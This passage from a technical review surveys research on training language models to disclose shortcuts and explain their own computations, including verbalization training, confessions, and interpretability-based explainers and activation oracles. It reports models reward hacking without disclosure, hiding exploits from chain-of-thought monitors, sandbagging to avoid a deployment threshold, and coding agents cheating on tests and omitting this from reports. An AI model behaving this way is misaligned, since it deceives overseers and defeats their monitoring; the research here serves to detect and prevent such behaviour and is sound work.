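| BCT | Before | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% | 71% |
| | After | Over 99% | 1% | 99% | 60% |
| VFT | Before | About 11% | 43% | 6% | 70% |
| | After | Over 99% | 94% | 6% | 63% |

(The 11% for VFT follows from its ECR and verbalization rate.)

BCT had the lowest ECR before reinforcement learning, so it would be the better choice if the later reward were sound. With the flawed reward, the BCT model still learned to follow the cues, and it disclosed them even less often than the unprepared model, with a verbalization rate of zero for three of the cues. VFT did not prevent hacking either, but an overseer who read the reasoning could have found nearly all of the hacking.

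### Why disclosure increased

Verbalization rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward does not score the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes about cues can more easily learn to exploit them openly, and their other figures support this. Before reinforcement learning, the VFT model wrongly claimed an influence in about 3% of the cases where a held-out cue had none. Combined with the figures in the table, this means that roughly 60% of the responses that cited a cue had been influenced by it, compared with about 6% of those that did not cite it. Responses that cited the cue were therefore much more likely to be rewarded, so GRPO would have reinforced citing it. In the unprepared model, silent hacks outnumbered disclosed ones by more than 11 to 1, so training mostly reinforced silent hacks.

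The same process encourages a model to claim an influence even when there was none. Turpin and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the verbalization rate and the share of uninfluenced answers for which the model correctly claims no influence. A model that always or never claims an influence scores 50%. The VFT model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, reached 77% partway through and fell to 57% near the end, when it cited a cue almost every time. If its verbalization rate was about 94% at that point, it also claimed an influence in roughly four out of five cases where the cue had not affected its answer. Few such cases remained by then, but the 94% is still weak evidence that the model could tell when a cue had affected it. Turpin and colleagues expect fewer false claims of influence when the training data contains a more realistic share of exploitable questions.

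Disclosures also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most named both the cued answer and the one the analysis supported. Afterward, most only stated that the model had a hint, so a reader can't tell what it would have answered without the hint. The VFT model also wrote similar phrases when there was no cue, for example that its "data" indicated an answer. These phrases could cause false alarms in a monitor.

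The main experiment held five cues out of VFT but included them in reinforcement learning, where the model could practice disclosing them. A second experiment left three cues out of both stages. The flawed reward still made the models follow these cues about 70% of the time. The VFT model disclosed them in 74% of cases. Its ECR was 15%, compared with 63% for the unprepared model and 66% for the BCT model. The second experiment is better evidence than the first that disclosure carries over to new shortcuts, though all the cues are fairly similar.

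These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of questions, and the cues are simple enough to follow without any reasoning. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that if exploiting a flaw takes several steps, a model that has learned to write about exploits might find some that it would otherwise have missed. In Hase and Potts's comparison, which had no flawed reward, simulation training increased disclosure more than VFT did.

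### Consistency without silence

BCT's loss scores every token of the target response, which never mentions the cue. It therefore trains the model both to disregard cues and to leave them out of its reasoning. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, separate the two by rewarding only the answer. Their method, Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), samples 128 responses to a question with the cue and 128 without it. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and $\hat{p}_{\text{ref}}$ is the share without the cue, response $i$ to the cued prompt has the reward

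$$r_i = -(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{ref}})(T_i - \hat{p}),$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises that answer's share from 5% to 40%, a response that gives it has a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and any other response has a reward of 0.14. The reward falls to zero once the shares match, and it is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the cue.

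The researchers used either RMCT or BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that contain an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on very hard questions with that cue and five others held out of training. RMCT reduced the influence of the held-out cues on both models, while BCT did so only for Llama. BCT substantially lowered the rate at which both models mentioned a cue when they had switched to the answer it suggested. RMCT did not significantly lower this rate for any held-out cue, though it did for GPT-OSS-20B on the training cue.

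BCT does seem to teach models not to mention cues, although accidental switches could in principle explain some of the drop. The models got at most about a quarter of these questions right, so their answers probably vary a lot between samples. If training makes a model less responsive to cues, a larger share of its remaining switches will be accidental, and a faithful explanation of an accidental switch wouldn't mention the cue. But RMCT reduced the cues' influence on Llama by about as much without a similar drop, and BCT made GPT-OSS-20B mention held-out cues less often without making it follow them less.

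Imran and colleagues did not train a model with a flawed reward after RMCT. A reward for cued answers would work against RMCT as directly as it did against BCT, so the model would probably learn to follow the cues again. After RMCT, though, the model might still disclose more, and reinforcement learning could build on that.

### Giving the reward model the missing evidence

A developer can also correct the reward. In the algebra task from Ferreira and colleagues, the prompt includes the solution, but models must not use it. A standard reward model gives correct answers high scores but lowers the score if the response admits using the solution. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to use the solution and write a derivation that hides its use.

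In a second task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a blank in a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The researchers replace the profession with a neutral word such as "person" to see whether the model's choice changes.

Their method uses the result of this kind of test as input for the reward model:

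1. The model responds to the original prompt and to a version without the solution or the profession.
2. If the two answers differ, a program adds a sentence to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
3. The reward model scores the response with the added sentence.
4. The best and worst of ten responses form a pair for DPO training.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer is correct (or stereotypical, in the pronoun task) and the other answer isn't. This removes some differences due to chance but requires knowing which answer the cue favors.

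The table shows the share of misleading explanations from Llama 3.1 8B. An explanation counts as misleading if the model gives the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue is present and doesn't acknowledge using it. The researchers took the majority answer from 16 samples and used two reward models, with 27 and 8 billion parameters:

| Preference training | Algebra, 27B | Algebra, 8B | Pronouns, 27B | Pronouns, 8B |
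|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Standard reward model | 33.9% | 34.0% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| Sentence added when the answers differ | 35.2% | 33.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Sentence added in the stricter version | 32.5% | 31.6% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

The method worked well for pronouns but hardly at all for algebra, where every trained model still gave more misleading explanations than the untrained one. The scoring may explain the difference. On average, the reward model scored a correct response above a wrong one even when the correct response acknowledged using the solution, so a copied solution could still win after the program had added the sentence. In the pronoun task, neither pronoun is correct, so correctness could not outweigh the penalty.

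The results were better when the researchers used the reward model only to select the best of 16 responses. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the stricter version removed 41% of the advantage from having the solution in the algebra task and 71% of the profession's effect in the pronoun task. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information about individual responses, not the wording.

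The method mostly discourages using the cue and does less to reward honesty about it. The program adds its sentence even to responses that already admit using the cue, so an honest response gains little over a silent one. But silent responses no longer have an advantage, which may be why models typically acknowledged the cue more often than after training with the standard reward model. As with VFT, the developer has to know the cue in advance, and must also be able to write a version of the prompt without it.

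### Rewarding a separate report

A model can reveal a shortcut in its reasoning but leave it out of its report to the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on coding tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the specification and the tests conflicted, but what the agents told the user varied widely by model. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, estimates that final reports mentioned such a conflict about 51% of the time when the agent had cheated and 83% when it hadn't.

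OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model's reports about its own answers directly. After answering, the model receives a system message prompting it to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The reward for the answer does not depend on the confession or its score.

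The rewards for the answer and the confession have to be separate. Suppose a model has exploited a flaw and earned an answer reward of 1. It earns another 1 if its confession convinces the judge, which happens 90% of the time when the confession is honest and 50% of the time when it falsely claims compliance.

| | Honest confession | False claim of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
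| An admission cancels the answer reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model's confession is rewarded separately from its answer, an honest confession will usually earn more reward than a dishonest one, even though the judge is easy to fool. A model that has exploited a test can show exactly how it did so, and the judge can check that claim more easily than it can search the whole answer for problems.

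OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Like the ECR, this figure appears to be a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess about a fifth of its violations. According to OpenAI, nearly all these failures occurred because the model was confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake.

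Another experiment tested confessions with a flawed reward. The model had to write sentences of a prescribed length, and a weak judge that was bad at counting words scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing labels such as "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to almost every violation. This supports the argument that a judge can reward honest confessions even if answers easily fool it, at least when a violation is easy to demonstrate.

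A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that honesty will remain the easiest path as models become more capable. When a model writes that it did nothing wrong, checking that claim is as hard as checking the original answer. In the calculation above, a model whose false claims were convincing more than 90% of the time would get more reward by lying. The word-count experiment doesn't settle this, because a count is easy to verify once someone points out the error.

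Confessions are also limited as explanations, because they report whether an answer complied, not what produced it. In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, training made the model much more likely to identify its bad behavior as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the prompt stated that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid the threshold. Monitors judging whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

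The confession method worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought, so it can help when there is no chain of thought to inspect. But *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the confession and the answer come from the same parameters, so training on confessions could change the answers even though the two are rewarded separately. That paper's method puts the honest reports in an add-on that developers switch off while the main model answers.

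### Shortcuts written into a prompt

Reinforcement learning stores a shortcut in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) leaves the parameters unchanged and improves the model's instructions instead. One model attempts a batch of tasks. A second model reads the attempts and their rewards, then revises the first model's system prompt. The method keeps revisions that raise the reward.

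They tried this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with three flawed rewards. The first rewards hinted wrong answers to MMLU questions. The second rewards agreeing with delusional beliefs, but only when the user trusts AI. The third comes from a grader that marks a word puzzle more leniently if the model leaves out the self-criticism the user asked for. They then compared the optimized prompts with the reasoning of models that had learned the same tasks through reinforcement learning.

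Among models that hacked often, the prompts stated the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The prompts also described it in detail, while reasoning that mentioned it usually did so in passing. Removing the passages about the exploit reduced hacking and improved performance on the intended task, which is good evidence that those passages influenced the models' behavior.

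The comparison favors prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that need no reasoning, so the trained models could use them without writing about them. Most of their runs also told the second model to look for exploits, though prompts appear to keep their advantage without that instruction. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. An optimized prompt describes a general strategy and doesn't explain any particular answer. It may be most useful for finding flaws in a reward before anyone trains a model on it.

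### Which objectives conflict with the task reward

Penalizing a model for what its reasoning says can teach it to hide a shortcut it still uses. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* summarizes attempts by Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) to predict when this happens. They divide the total reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning text and a part that depends only on the output. The two parts are *in conflict* if text that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. The parts are *orthogonal* if some text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because the model can still say in capitals that it is using a shortcut. The parts are *aligned* if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that improves the output, as a reward for sound reasoning steps might.

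The researchers tested these categories on two tasks: inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitors could no longer follow the reasoning after training with conflicting rewards, but could still follow it after training with orthogonal or aligned ones. For example, a length penalty in the coin task made the model use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

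By this classification, BCT conflicts with the flawed reward that Turpin and colleagues used, because BCT trains the model to write reasoning that ignores the cue, while the reward requires an answer that follows it. The framework doesn't fit exactly, since the two apply at different times, but the outcome matched its prediction. Ferreira and colleagues' standard reward model creates a conflict by itself, since it favors both correct answers and reasoning that doesn't mention the forbidden solution. Their added sentence reduces the conflict by making the use of the solution visible regardless of what is in the explanation.

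VFT does not conflict with the flawed reward, because the model can name a cue and follow it in the same response. Confessions don't conflict with it either, as long as admissions don't lower the model's reward. RMCT conflicts with the flawed reward over which answer the model should give, but doesn't restrict what the model can write in its reasoning.

Avoiding a conflict isn't enough to produce disclosure. The framework assumes that the reasoning is already transparent and that the model needs it to reach the output. Neither was true of Turpin and colleagues' unprepared model, which disclosed only 11% of its hacks although nothing penalized it for disclosing more. Reasoning may also become less informative even when the reward leaves it out. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking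 reasoning too.

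## Training on measurements of the model's internal states

Written reasoning can also become less informative because models need it less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it more urgent to inspect the computation directly. Researchers can also use measurements of a model's internal states to improve explanations, by training a model to state the results in words.

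An activation is a transformer's internal state at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, it consists of 4,096 numbers, and the model computes one activation at each of its 32 layers for every token. A single number seldom corresponds to anything recognizable, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of all possible activations. One direction might correspond to city names. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ is a feature's direction, the dot product $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how active the feature is. A sparse autoencoder finds such directions by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of them.

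Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, turn interpretability measurements into training data. Let $M$ be the target model, $q$ a question about its internals, and $T(M, q)$ the answer that an interpretability procedure gives, written as a sentence. A second model, the explainer, has parameters $\theta$ and minimizes

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_\theta(E = T(M, q) \mid q)\big],$$

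where $E$ is the explanation. This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, except that the target text reports the result of an experiment on $M$. The target model stays fixed throughout, and the explainer starts as a copy of it or as some other model. The researchers tried three kinds of question.

### What a feature responds to

The first loss trains the explainer to describe the text that activates a feature. To decide which description is right, a simulator model reads a candidate description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text. The best description is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the real activity:

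$$T_{\text{feat}}(M, v, \ell) = \underset{E}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{corr}_t\big(a_v(x, \ell, t),\, \hat{a}(x, t, E)\big)\big].$$

Here $a_v$ is the activity of feature $v$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat{a}$ is the simulator's prediction. Suppose a feature is active only on "Tokyo" and "Paris" in "She flew from Tokyo to Paris". The description "city names" predicts this pattern exactly, so its correlation is 1. "Places in Japan" predicts activity only on "Tokyo", so its correlation is 0.63.

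Li and colleagues trained the explainer on existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database in which a language model has labeled each feature based on example texts. The explainer's input is a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?", with the vector $v$ inserted in place of a word's embedding.

They tested explainers of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,550 features that they had left out of training. A judge model compared each description with Neuronpedia's label, and the simulator measured how well it predicted the feature's activity. The simulator also scored descriptions of whole activations, which never appeared in training. All scores are out of 100:

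| Explainer | Agreement with label | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared conversion | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
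| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The nearest-neighbor method finds the most similar training feature and repeats its label, so its score shows how well memorization alone would do. The trained copy of the target scores 18 points higher on agreement with the labels. The untrained row reports the best of five attempts, which favors that baseline.

Li and colleagues say a model has "privileged access" when it describes itself better than another model trained on the same data does. But the table also shows that near-copies of the target, such as Llama 3 8B, describe it as well as it describes itself. Llama 3 8B has the same architecture as the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and had very similar training. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B has longer activation vectors, so it reads the target's vectors through a learned conversion. It does worse than Qwen when the conversion starts out random,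 but its scores rose sharply when the researchers first fitted the conversion to make the target's activations resemble its own. Much of other models' disadvantage therefore seems to come from reading activations in an unfamiliar form.

The method needs few labeled examples. With 1,024 labeled features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, the trained copy of Llama reached about 54 points, which is 71% of its final agreement score and close to the 58.5 that the nearest-neighbor method reached with every label. Qwen reached only about 25 points, or 35% of its final score. Labeling features is expensive, so a developer could label a small share of them and have the model describe the rest.

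### What happens when an activation is swapped

A description of a feature records when it is active but not what it does. The second loss addresses this by training the explainer to predict the result of activation patching:

$$T_{\text{patch}}(M, x, \ell, t) = d\Big(M(x),\; M\big(x;\, h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)\Big).$$

The arrow means that the activation from input $x'$ replaces the one from $x$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $d$ compares the two outputs.

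In the Paris and Rome example, the prompt "Paris is the capital of" also lists the allowed replies: France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown. The target model answers France. To make one training example, the program does the following:

1. It runs the target on "Rome is the capital of" with the same options, and saves the activations at "Rome" in the first eight layers.
2. It averages these into a single vector $v$.
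3. It runs the Paris prompt again, but puts $v$ in place of the activations at "Paris" in those eight layers. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual.
4. If the answer is now Italy, the target sentence is that the most likely output would change to Italy. If it is still France, the target sentence is that the output would remain unchanged from France.

The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the vector, and the token and layers where the patch goes. It never sees the word "Rome". To get the answer right by reasoning about the mechanism, it would have to recognize Rome in the vector and also judge whether a change at that place reaches the output. The place matters a good deal. In the training data for Llama, patches at the last token of the city's name changed the answer in 92% of cases when they covered the first eight layers, but in only 36% when they covered the last eight. By then,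 later tokens have probably already picked up which city the prompt is about. (The researchers had filtered the examples to balance changed and unchanged answers, so these are not natural rates.)

### What happens when part of the input is removed

The third loss asks about the input instead of an activation. If $\tilde{x}$ is a part of the prompt $x$, the measurement is

$$T_{\text{input}}(M, x, \tilde{x}) = d\big(M(x),\, M(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big).$$

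The prompts are MMLU questions with an added line such as "Hint: The answer is B", where the option is random. The explainer has to state whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. Cheah and colleagues tried similar training with only the yes-or-no question.

For patching and removal, an explanation is an exact match if it correctly states both whether the output changes and what it becomes:

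| Target | Explainer | Patching, exact match | Removal, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Each model is the best explainer of itself, even Llama, which is the weaker explainer overall. Training makes a large difference, though the 8.9% exact match for untrained Qwen may be too low. That model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and when the answer was unchanged, it named the answer correctly in 96.4% of cases. Given these figures and its other scores, its exact match should be roughly 20% or more, which is still far below the 83.4% reached with training.

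It is less clear how much of this success depends on reading the activations. When the researchers trained Qwen on patching without giving it the vector, its exact-match score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score with the vector. Most of the score must therefore come from the prompt, the position of the patch, and familiarity with how Qwen completes such prompts.

The counts that Li and colleagues give for Llama support the same conclusion. A lookup table that predicts the more common outcome for each combination of patched layers and replaced token type would score about 74 on predicting whether the answer changes (F1, averaged over changed and unchanged cases). Llama scored 73.9 without the vector and 77.5 with it. The explainer has learned something true about where patches take effect in the target, but it seems to rely mostly on a general rule and only slightly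 on the particular activation.

The removal task does not require knowledge of the model's internals. A random hint should agree with Qwen's own answer about a quarter of the time. Qwen's answer changed in two thirds of the test cases, so it must have followed nearly nine in ten of the hints that disagreed with it. An explainer could therefore answer the question without using the hint, then predict a change whenever its answer differs from the hint. If its answers always matched the target's, it would be right about 92% of the time. A copy of Qwen can do this better than Llama can because it tends to choose the same answers as Qwen. The removal scores are therefore weak evidence about access to internal states, whether or not this kind of advantage counts as self-knowledge.

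### What the trained explainer does not explain

As with OPeX, the target stays fixed, so the explainer is a different model from the one it describes. Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a copy of Llama, but the copy still describes the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. A developer could keep both models and ask the explainer about the original. If the developer deployed the explainer as the assistant instead, someone would have to measure its internals again to check whether the descriptions still hold.

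The labels also limit what training can achieve. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score. About 44% of these scores came from vague or incorrect Neuronpedia labels, about 27% from clear mistakes by the explainer, 18% from features that are active too rarely to characterize, and 11% from errors by the judge. For example, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described phrases that express contrast, but the feature's label describes technical terms about computation.

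In that case the explainer did better than its training data, and its average simulator score was also slightly higher than that of the labels (45.1 compared with 43.3). Random errors in labels can cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors would not. If the labeling model always described features by topic and missed their grammatical role, the explainer would learn to do the same, and its agreement with held-out labels would be misleadingly high. Patching and removal avoid this problem because their labels are the target model's observed outputs.

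The biggest gap is between answering set questions and giving an explanation. Each question specifies which feature, patch or hint to consider, and the researchers trained a separate explainer for each of the three kinds. A model explaining an answer would have to find the influential factor itself. Cheah and colleagues' models did not do this even after learning to recognize influences, and these experiments provide no evidence that training on internal measurements would be different. The researchers who trained the explainers recommend checking such descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

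### Translating activations into text

A related line of work trains a model to answer any question about an activation. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA, along with a training method called latent interpretation tuning. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a language model first writes a control prompt, for instance an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about it. The program runs the target model on the control prompt and saves an activation $h$. A decoder then learns to produce the answer $a$ from the activation and the question $q$, without seeing the prompt:

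$$L = -\log p_\phi(a \mid h, q).$$

The loss is similar to the one above, but the label comes from the text that produced the activation, and no experiment checks whether the target model uses the information. If an activation encodes the word "pirate" and the model doesn't use it, the correct answer is still "pirate". The decoder learns to report what can be recovered from an activation, which may include information that doesn't affect the output.

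Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. To Pan and colleagues' questions they added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task that needs no labels: predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones the activations belong to. The resulting activation oracle reads an activation $v_i$ through a placeholder token in its prompt. After an early layer, the program changes the oracle's own state $h_i$ at that token to

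$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|},$$

so that the inserted activation is always as strong as the state already there.

They tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one set, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. When given activations from a conversation that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another set, a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles could do this even though their training had never included activations from a fine-tuned model.

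A decoder can also succeed by reconstructing the target's input text and answering from that, without interpreting anything. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food. They then gave the target only the text "My name is Maria Silva", so reconstructing it would not reveal the answer. For the open models, accuracy was about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracles therefore recover some information that is in the model but not in the text, though unreliably. They also give answers when they have little basis for them, because training never teaches them to express uncertainty.

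One proposed remedy, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to recover the source text from an activation, then has a separate, frozen model answer questions from the recovered text. Readers can check the answers against that text, which should make invented answers easier to catch. But the method is designed to recover the target model's input, and explaining the target's own answer also requires knowing how it used that input.

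Natural language autoencoders are trained without questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

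This reward does not require descriptions to be true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. Suppose the first model wrote "a dentist's waiting room" for every activation related to sarcasm. The second could learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation, and the pair would receive full reward. Anwar and colleagues' information reward had the same weakness, and was highest for encoded reasoning that only the model itself could read. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training. Both models start as copies of the target, which may be why they keep using words with their ordinary meanings.

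*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an autoencoder's descriptions of activations with an activation oracle's answers about the same activations and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. This could mean that at least one tool is unfaithful, but both could still be accurate, because an activation contains many kinds of information and each tool may report a different part. A reader therefore cannot assume that a single description is complete.

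### Comparing internal readouts with written reasoning

A description of internal states could also serve as a check on a chain of thought. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS for this purpose. It relies on the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation in the middle of the network disposes the model to write later. The lens matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Applying it to an activation and then using the model's normal output step gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

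$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions can make the average noisy, and developed a version that mostly discards them.

VERITAS divides each chain of thought into five phases. For questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, it computes the average difference between their activations at each layer and phase, and uses the lens to find the words that best match that difference. On one dataset, the words most typical of faithful chains included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then labels a new chain faithful or unfaithful based on how strongly its activations align with such words, at which layers and phases, and how the alignment changes during the reasoning.

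On five datasets, the detector's balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) averaged 0.749 with activations from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.737 with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing method for each model scored 0.655 and 0.644. Judge models that read only the text averaged 0.575 and 0.502, but they had just 7 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger judges might narrow the gap. When the researchers froze the whole detector and applied it to other datasets, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy, or about two thirds of its advantage over chance.

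VERITAS usually measures the internal states of a model reading the reasoning, not those of the model that wrote it. The chains came from a variety of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and VERITAS replayed them through Qwen or Llama to obtain activations. A different model's activations cannot reveal a computation that the original writer left out, so the method mostly does not compare what a model wrote with what that model computed, although its name suggests that it does. It must instead detect properties of the question and the text that tend to accompany unfaithful reasoning. On the dataset where it scored highest, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges a hint, which is a property of the text. Running the detector on the activations of the model that wrote each chain would test the idea better.

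According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Published results support this caution. An oracle that names a secret word 21% of the time gives an investigator a lead that earlier tools would usually have missed, and the investigator can test it by other means. If a developer instead rewarded explanations for agreeing with the oracle, the reward would not include that check, and about four in five of the secret words the oracle supplied as the correct answer would be wrong.

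## Whether trained explanations track the model or copy their labels

Training changes a model's behavior, so its labels can go out of date, and a model that reproduces them perfectly may be describing an earlier version of itself. A separate explainer, like the one Li and colleagues trained, avoids this problem, but a developer who wants a deployed model to explain itself can't use one.

Suppose a model answers A when the prompt contains the line "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't. The label for this question is that the answer would change to B without the hint. By the end of training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation is that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that copies its labels would still write that the answer would change.

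Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, use such cases to test whether explanations track the trained model or copy their labels. They score each explanation against the behavior of the original model, which supplied the labels (*Orig*), and against the trained model's current behavior (*Self*). The two scores can differ only on questions where the two models behave differently.

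### Introspective coupling

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer questions about how its response would change without a given cue. Their loss has two terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid p)\big)\big].$$

The first trains the model to give the explanation $e$ when it receives the question $q$. The second penalizes its answers $y$ to ordinary prompts $p$ for drifting away from those of the original model $\pi_{\theta_0}$. They tried three tasks, with a separate model for each:

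- In the hint task, the cue is a suggested answer to an MMLU question.
- In the moral judgment task, the model decides whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly. The cue is a system prompt that presents the post as someone else's story.
- In the refusal task, the cue is a system prompt that gives the user a role, such as a sex education teacher, and the model either complies with a request or refuses.

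The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. On all three tasks, the explanations fitted the current model better than the original, although every label described the original. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. Where the two models' correct explanations differed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. On the hint task overall, they were correct for the current model in about 88% of cases and for the original in 78.5%. Without the penalty, the behavior drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

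The refusal result is the weakest. The training data also contained almost no cases in which removing the cue would make the model start refusing, so the model never learned to predict that outcome.

Alternatively, the model's behavior may have drifted toward something easier to describe. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of the drifted model. The copy was right about the drifted model only 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the drifted model itself.

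Guo and colleagues found stronger evidence against copying when they trained Qwen entirely on labels from Llama 3.1 8B. The penalty kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones, and its behavior did not move toward Llama's. The same explanation was correct for both models on only 53% of questions, so a perfect copy of Llama's labels would have described Qwen correctly only a little more than half the time. Qwen's explanations correctly described its own behavior in 69% of cases.

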